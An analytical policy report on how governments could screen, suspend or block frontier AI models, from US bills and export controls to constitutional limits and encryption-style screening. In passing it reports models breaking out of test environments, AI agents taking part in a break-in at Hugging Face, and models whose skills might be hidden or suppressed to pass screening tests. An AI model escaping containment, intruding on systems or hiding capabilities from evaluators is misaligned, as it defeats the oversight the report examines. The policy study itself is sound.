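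In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that four other members, two from each party, joined them. Like the state laws, the draft would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and risk reports. These developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit their compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would certify these auditors and that the draft would establish CAISI by law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

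Obernolte and Trahan then introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. It keeps the reports and audits and adds a power to stop a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* says a provisional order could last up to about 45 days and a final order generally up to 90, and that the secretary could renew the final order.

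The FRONTIER Act would also close much of the gap in state incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have to report unauthorized access to weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, which would include the accidents of summer 2026.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress leaked to Politico on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would need no license, and safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has an interest in making its own models hard to block, but the court requirement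 would also protect its competitors.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Energy Secretary | Auditors that CAISI certifies | Commerce Secretary, for emergency orders | A court |
| Criterion | Compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Evidence | Classified tests, with no pass mark | Developer's reports and an audit | Written finding; a preliminary one at first | Enough to persuade the court |
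| Process for the developer | A report of the test results | An audit by a firm it hires | Orders that expire unless renewed | A court case before any block |
| Consequence | No release without taking part; daily fines | Public reports and audits | Suspension or restriction | A block on the model |
| State laws | No override | Three-year override on AI development | Override on risk reports, audits and incident reports | Override of some laws |
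| Last known status | In committee since September 2025 | Discussion draft | In committee since July 2026 | Under revision |

The two bills in committee appear to have stalled. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill after its referral in September 2025, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed referral as the FRONTIER Act's latest action in early September 2026.

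Another proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress describes it and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to create some of the powers and safeguards the Center wants. Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act that would cover models based on their capabilities. TheZvi calls this approach "tricky but in theory great" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

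The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would each put a public standard into law and make the government justify a block. But someone would still have to decide whether a test result shows "imminent catastrophic risk". If a model solved Zero Energy, the UK's simulated company network, in every run, one Commerce Secretary might think a catastrophe was imminent, while another might want evidence that a real attacker was about to use the model. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by listing the evidence a finding must address, such as success against defended networks, the strength of the safeguards and the number of people with access.

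### Overriding the states

Supporters of a federal override can fairly argue that a company should not have to satisfy fifty different AI laws. Frontier developers currently face a smaller burden than that, because three states have copied one template. A company can also meet New York's and Illinois's shorter reporting deadlines with a single 72-hour procedure.

DLA Piper warns that the Great American AI Act could displace all three state laws. The override would last three years, and Roll Call reports that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the idea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would replace the states' rules on transparency, incidents, whistleblowers and audits with its own. This makes the override easier to defend than one that left no rules in place.

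PolicyRisk describes the FRONTIER Act's override of state law as more limited. States could not create new duties for developers on risk reports, audits or catastrophic incidents, but they could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own AI purchases. This seems a reasonable trade if the federal incident rules are broader than the states' and someone enforces them. If Congress overrode the state laws and then gave CAISI too little money to supervise auditors, developers could face less oversight than before.

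Illinois offers another way to avoid duplication. It will let a developer comply with its law by following equivalent federal rules, if those rules include audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could encourage other states to do the same without banning their laws.

### Clear authority from Congress

Officials can block a model only if a law allows it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law to require developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model, much as drug companies need approval before selling a drug. The reason is the major-questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

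The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, makes this argument more relevant to AI. The court held that the law President Trump had relied on, which let him "regulate" imports, did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, used the major-questions doctrine to reach that result, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

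A developer could make a similar argument against the export controls on Fable 5. Congress let Commerce control exports of technology, but it did not clearly authorize the department to take a commercial service away from American customers. The government could reply that Congress wrote export law broadly so that officials could respond to new dangers. It could also point out that only three of the nine justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case.

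The outcome may depend on how much authority the president has over the subject without a statute. According to a Lawfare analysis, courts following Gorsuch's approach ask whether the president would have any constitutional authority left if the statute did not apply, and civilian export controls are one area where they could ask this. The government has a fairly strong claim when it keeps model weights from a foreign army, but a much weaker one when it stops an American company from serving a hospital in Ohio. A new law would avoid most of this dispute, so a president who wants the power has good reason to ask Congress for it.

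### The First Amendment arguments

Blocking a model may also restrict speech. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* argues that because a language model produces words, the government has no more right to regulate AI than to regulate the *New York Times*. One reader replied that most proposed rules concern conduct, such as safety testing, and that an AI agent acting for someone is not much like a newspaper.

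The reader has the better argument on testing and reporting. A ban on release is a harder case, because people use these models to read and write. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and what people use it to write, but not its weights. They discuss *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged the export license he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court treated his software as speech. On appeal, judges distinguished code that humans read from code that only instructs a machine, but the case left no binding precedent. Weights look more like code that only instructs a machine, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument.

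Recent Supreme Court decisions help the government somewhat. Mondaq's *Supreme Court 2025* describes two rulings that upheld technology laws, one on age checks for pornography sites and the other on foreign-owned platforms. The court used intermediate scrutiny, a fairly forgiving test for rules that burden speech without targeting its content. A rule against models that can break into networks on their own might qualify for that test. A rule against models that explain how to grow a pathogen is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the danger lies in what the model tells its user. The constitutional case for a restriction may therefore be easiest to make for hacking, which is also the danger that evaluators can test most directly.

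Open-weight models add another difficulty, because publishing the weights looks more like publishing a document than running a service. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable notes that export rules already exempt widely available software, partly to protect free access to information. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate these models. Since nobody knows whether weights are speech, Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that Congress build First Amendment protections into any licensing system from the start.

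### Standards, deadlines and judges

The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before theaters could show them. The Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and to either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period. A judge then had to decide promptly. For AI, this would mean written standards for approving or refusing a model, a deadline for officials, and quick access to a judge. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept approval rules as an "administrative prior restraint", a form of advance control that can be lawful with proper safeguards.

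Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat it as a classic prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This would matter for the encryption findings of December 2026 if officials ever tried to order silence rather than request it.

They consider due process a smaller obstacle, but they advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that has already released a model has more to lose from a sudden ban than one that has only planned a training run, so giving the first company more protection would be sensible.

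Updating the rules quickly enough is the difficult part. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary agency rulemaking is too slow for AI, and changing the compute threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would take a new act of Congress. It would be better for Congress to define the kind of harm and set the burden of proof, and let an agency update the tests under a published procedure.

The FRONTIER Act already includes a clear grant of power, a requirement for a written finding, and time limits, but the limits are long. If Commerce issued a provisional order and then a final one, each for the maximum term, a model could be unavailable for about 135 days before anyone had to renew the restriction. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Anthropic's draft protects developers more by requiring the government to go to court first, but an emergency law would also need a way to stop a model for a day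 or two while a judge reads the evidence.

### The Atlantic Council's reforms

In response to the Fable 5 shutdown, the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then put them into law. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how to distinguish a bug that a developer can patch from a national-security emergency, and what notice and appeal a developer gets. Technical details of the tests could stay classified.

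The proposal would also separate testing from enforcement. CAISI would review models, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would provide threat information, and BIS could impose a restriction only after a written finding from CAISI. Commerce published no such finding when it restricted Fable 5. The council recognizes that CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director. It also warns that companies may stop volunteering information if that information can lead to a ban, and it says the threshold for review should therefore not depend on what they volunteer.

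Finally, before suspending public access to a widely used model, the government would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would receive the finding within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

The finding and the notice to Congress would have mattered most in the Fable 5 case, since Commerce lifted those controls before 30 days had passed. But "ongoing harm" is too strict a test. If a model could help someone release a pathogen, officials should be able to act before people get sick. The FRONTIER Act's standard of "imminent" risk is better for that case, as long as officials have to explain in the finding why the danger is close.

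Any of these safeguards would also need to cover the powers officials already have. If Congress created a careful emergency procedure but left export-control law unchanged, Commerce could keep sending private letters under that law. The Center for American Progress therefore proposes applying its safeguards regardless of which authority an administration uses, and extending them to restrictions on open-weight models.

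## How the cases compare

No government in these cases published both the capability level at which it would step in and the test it would use to measure that capability.

| Case | Authority | Criterion | Evidence | Process for the developer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden reporting duty, 2023–25 | Commerce, under the Defense Production Act | Training compute above 10^26 | The company's own count | Written questions, with 30 days to answer (proposed) | Reports only |
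| Biden license for model weights | Commerce, under export-control law | Closed model above 10^26 | The company's own count | License application | License to send weights abroad; never enforced |
| CAISI testing | Voluntary agreements | No pass mark | CAISI's tests, few of them public | Whatever the agreement provides | None automatic |
| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | Defense Secretary, under two procurement statutes | Supply-chain risk | A memo, with no test of the model | Notice afterwards, then the courts | Exclusion from Pentagon work |
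| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director, under a presidential order | Classified hacking threshold | Classified benchmark | No stated notice, reasons or appeal | Up to 30 days of early access, if the developer agrees |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls | Commerce, under export-control law | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A jailbreak report and unpublished analysis | Private letter, about 90 minutes to comply | Both models offline; all controls lifted after 18 days |
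| GPT-5.6 preview | White House request | None published | Unpublished tests | Private talks | Limited release for 13 days |
| White House accord | Company promises | The company's own standards | Outside audit | Reports to its own board | No stated penalty |
| UK AISI testing | Voluntary agreements | No pass mark | Published tests | Whatever the agreement provides | None automatic |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Compute above 10^25, or designation | Compute count, then evaluations | Written reply and court review | Safety duties, fines, possible recall |
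| State laws | State officials | Compute above 10^26; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | The company's own risk assessments; an audit in Illinois | Published duties and deadlines | Fines, but no power to block a model for its abilities |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Written finding | Orders that expire unless renewed | Temporary suspension |

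### Public triggers and public tests

The published numerical triggers are all based on size. The Biden rules and the EU use training compute, and the states also use revenue. A developer can tell from its own plans and accounts whether it exceeds these limits. The EU can also designate smaller models based on seven criteria, without specifying how much each one counts, so a developer can't tell in the same way whether its model will be designated.

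CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have published tests of what models can do, but neither has said that any score would lead to a specific consequence. American officials have kept a finished model from the general public in two documented cases, through the letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI. The US government did not publish a test or its criteria for intervening in either case.

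Some of this is understandable, because a developer can check only inputs such as compute before training. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) nevertheless argues that the capability benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is a sounder basis for review than Biden's order. The paper is right about what to measure, but a benchmark improves decisions only if officials use it. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) points out that Commerce restricted Fable 5 before the classified testing could have started.

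### One model under every regime

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak, that takes about 140 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $280 million, or a seventh of the company's revenue, so the company wants to know the rules before it starts. The finished model is good at finding serious software flaws. Three days after release, a researcher reports a jailbreak that gets past its safeguards, though nobody has been hurt.

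Before training, the company can check where it stands under EU and state rules. The run is 20 times the EU threshold and twice the states'. Under Biden's proposed reporting rule, the company would have had to notify BIS of the run up to six months in advance. Biden's license requirement for model weights would have mattered only if the company wanted to store the model abroad. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the license requirement also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

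Executive Order 14409 lets the company ask the government whether its unfinished model is covered, but the company can't work out the answer itself. It also can't determine from published information whether Commerce might send an export-control letter.

To release the model in Europe, the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will exceed the threshold, and then assess and reduce the model's risks. Once all three state laws are in force, it also has to publish a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessment. It can offer the model to CAISI, the UK institute and the NSA, but doesn't have to. None of these systems requires anyone to approve the release. The White House could still ask the company to wait, as it asked OpenAI, without showing any evidence, but the company could legally refuse.

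The jailbreak would probably not count as a reportable incident in the states or the EU, because it has caused no harm. CAISI or the UK institute could test it and give advice. Officials with the power to take the model away would need very different showings:

- The Commerce Department could send an "is informed" letter that afternoon. It would have to find an unacceptable risk that the model would reach foreign military intelligence, but wouldn't have to show the company its evidence first.
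- The European Commission could impose an interim ban if it saw an urgent risk of serious damage and had initial evidence that the company had broken the Act. An intentional or negligent breach could also bring a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, or $60 million.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, if it passed, the Commerce Secretary could act provisionally on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk.
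- Under the bill that Anthropic drafted, the government would have to persuade a judge of such a risk before blocking the model.

The states could fine the company if it had failed to follow its own framework. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.05 percent of its revenue.

The Pentagon could get involved if it used the model. If the company satisfied Commerce by training the model to refuse more hacking requests, that training could count as manipulating the model under the Washington appeals court's ruling. An exclusion would be unlikely, but there is no published rule on how to satisfy both departments.

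### What secrecy protects

Classifying a realistic hacking test makes sense because the test can contain attack methods that still work, and because a full list of what the NSA checks would show adversaries what it doesn't check.

Publishing the threshold in words would reveal much less. If the government announced that it reviews any model able to take over an undefended company network by itself, a foreign spy would learn little that isn't already in the UK institute's reports. An exact score is more sensitive, because a spy might infer from it how much the government thinks its own networks can withstand.

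Secrecy also stops developers from training a model to pass. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on a software test that no developer had seen, which is a good reason to hide the questions but a weaker reason to hide the pass mark. Schools, for example, publish pass marks for exams whose questions they keep secret.

However, companies can design around a published limit. After BIS set limits on advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia legally developed chips for China that fell below them, as CSET explains. It designed these chips to stay under the limit on how fast chips exchange data. BIS concluded that they could still provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, and it stopped using data-exchange speed as a measure a year after setting the limits.

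An AI developer could similarly avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just below it and letting the finished model run longer on each answer. Avoiding a capability threshold is less of a problem, because a developer that makes its model worse at hacking to escape review has done roughly what the government wanted, unless the skill is only hidden.

The best argument for discretion is speed. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security defended issuing its 2022 chip limits without first proposing them for comment. It wrote that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts. A delay of a few days could let copies of an open-weight model spread.

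But an agency can move quickly without keeping its rules secret, as BIS did in 2022. After publishing its rule, BIS received 43 comments covering 78 topics and simplified the calculation that chip exporters had to do.

Private letters can also accompany public limits. The 2023 version of the chip rule gave companies 30 days before it took effect. BIS then told Nvidia that the limits applied to some of its chips immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia lost its month of preparation but could still check its products against the public limits, whereas Anthropic had no such limits to consult when it received its letter.

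Officials need some freedom to deal with dangers that nobody listed. A broadly worded emergency power can cover such dangers, and Congress could publish its wording without knowing what the next danger will be.

### What developers and allies lose

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. Otherwise, the company in the example would spend $280 million before finding out. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the current arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also criticizes the arrangement, arguing that the voluntary program had become involuntary preapproval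 in practice.

Published criteria also make unequal treatment easier to see. If a threshold is secret, a company that loses out cannot check whether officials applied it fairly. Large developers may not mind this secrecy much. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that big companies confident of their influence can gain more from shaping officials' discretion than from comprehensive regulation. If so, their willingness to cooperate is poor evidence that the process is fair to smaller competitors.

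Errors are also easier to correct in public. The United States used to require a license to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. In January 2002, the president raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), mainly on the grounds that ten named manufacturers would soon make machines that fast widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that Congress's auditors contacted all ten and found only one making such a machine.

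Publication didn't prevent that mistake, but it helped auditors find it within eight months. Congress had also required the president to justify the change and the auditors to review it. Auditors with security clearances could examine the NSA's threshold too if Congress told them to, but they would find it harder to ask ten companies whether the reasoning was sound.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that businesses may need controls wherever they have built a restricted model into their own tools, because foreign employees might use it without knowing. A bank in London could avoid this problem by choosing a model that the US government can't cut off. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) expects that US restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign sales, but the restrictions on Fable 5 may not have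 lasted long enough to show whether that is right.

Allied governments can adopt a published limit or dispute it. In 2002 the United States raised the computer limit without the agreement of the 32 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on goods with both military and civilian uses. State Department officials told the auditors that this might make later agreements harder to reach. The NSA could brief Britain privately about its AI threshold, but it could not realistically ask 32 countries to adopt a threshold it won't disclose.

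On balance, secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions and hardest for the procedure, because a hacker gains nothing from learning how long a review lasts, who signs the decision or how a company can appeal.

### Encryption as a model for public screening

As a compromise, De Mooy proposes that the government publish a screening limit and keep the detailed tests behind it classified. Export controls on encryption have worked somewhat like this for years.

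The limits are in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length*. The special encryption controls apply to a product whose key is longer than:

- 56 bits, for symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock a message
- 512 bits, for systems such as RSA that depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers
- 112 bits, for elliptic-curve encryption

A symmetric key of n bits has 2^n possible values. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Key length therefore measures the effort needed to read the message, which matters to a spy agency.

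Exceeding the limit rarely prevents a company from exporting its product. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the makers of many products classify the products themselves and submit a report. Makers of more sensitive products answer a technical questionnaire and wait 30 days. If BIS hasn't objected by then, they can export to the customers the rule allows. A coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the requests.

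The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also relaxed the system as encryption became common. Its *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) dropped the 30-day wait for most mass-market products and kept it for a few categories.

Several parts of this would transfer well to AI. A company can tell whether it has to submit its product without knowing how the reviewers will assess it. If BIS doesn't respond within 30 days, that counts as approval, although BIS can pause the 30-day period when it needs more information. Executive Order 14409 also allows 30 days, but the Brennan Center notes that nobody knows what happens if the time runs out before the testers finish. De Mooy wants release to be the default unless officials invoke a specific law and state their reasons.

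The encryption rule publicly describes dangerous hacking products. Its list for closer review includes encryption software with penetration abilities "capable of attacking, denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing" computer networks. The government could publish a similar description for AI models without revealing any test questions.

The comparison is weaker for measurement. An engineer chooses a key length before building the product and can check it in the design, whereas a developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and the result depends on how much computing power the testers allow.

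Updates cause a similar problem. A company has to send BIS a new request if it changes how its product encrypts data, but not for an ordinary patch. AI developers can't always tell which kind of update they have made. For example, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better on the UK's simulated attack but kept the same name.

The 56-bit limit for encryption now covers almost every product, because ordinary products commonly use 128-bit symmetric keys. How a product is classified therefore depends mostly on the written categories. For AI, too, a good description of worrying abilities may remain useful longer than a score.

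### Lessons from computers and chips

Limits on computer hardware are a closer match for AI because the technology improved so quickly. The president revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it almost a thousandfold over eight years, or more than doubling it every year. A compute threshold for AI would need similar revisions.

The computer limit also applied to one machine at a time. In 2000 it was 28,000 MTOPS for countries of concern, but buyers could link uncontrolled machines to reach 70,000, according to GAO, whose *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for this reason. Experts did not agree on a better measure until 2004.

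AI agents may cause the same problem. De Mooy points out that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together. A thousand copies of a model that scores just below a threshold might complete an attack that no single copy could. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A screening test would therefore have to cover groups of agents as well as single models.

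For chips, BIS responded to Nvidia's workaround by combining several metrics. Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip needs a regular license for certain destinations if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it needs the license. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 500 square millimeters has a density of 4, so it qualifies for lighter treatment.

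The calculation is fiddly, but an outsider can repeat it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relies on this repeatability in allowing case-by-case review of some chip exports to China. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal has to confirm the chips' specifications before they ship. Two competent laboratories should get the same speed for the same chip, but hacking scores for the same model can differ between competent teams, as they did in CAISI's two reports on GLM-5.2.

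### A screen without an agreed unit

Nobody has found a unit for measuring dangerous capability comparable to bits or operations per second. CAISI's ability scale has no fixed point at which harm begins. The UK's time horizon comes closest because it is measured in hours of expert work, but it changes with the computing budget.

A public screen could still work, because it only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. The government could announce, for example, that it reviews any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or that completes a named public attack test at least once in ten attempts with a fixed budget. Some harmless models would exceed one of these limits, and their developers would lose up to a month. That delay is acceptable for a review, but the limits would be far too crude for a ban.

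Developers could train a model to do badly on the public part, so the screen also needs the compute threshold. Small models could still fall below both limits. The government would need the power to call in a model below the limits, as the European Commission has, and should have to give written reasons each time. Otherwise officials could use the exception so often that the published limits would mean little.

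Such a system would only partly help the company in the example, which would know before spending $280 million that a review was coming, but not whether the model would pass the classified tests. De Mooy's answer to that uncertainty is a short, fixed list of possible outcomes, from release to restriction under a named law, each with a written explanation and an appeal to another authority.

A screen before release would help even less with the jailbreak on the third day. To respond to a jailbreak like that, officials would need a published emergency standard specifying how much a jailbreak must add to what attackers can already do, and whether the comparison includes other AI models. Commerce and Anthropic did not agree on either point in June.
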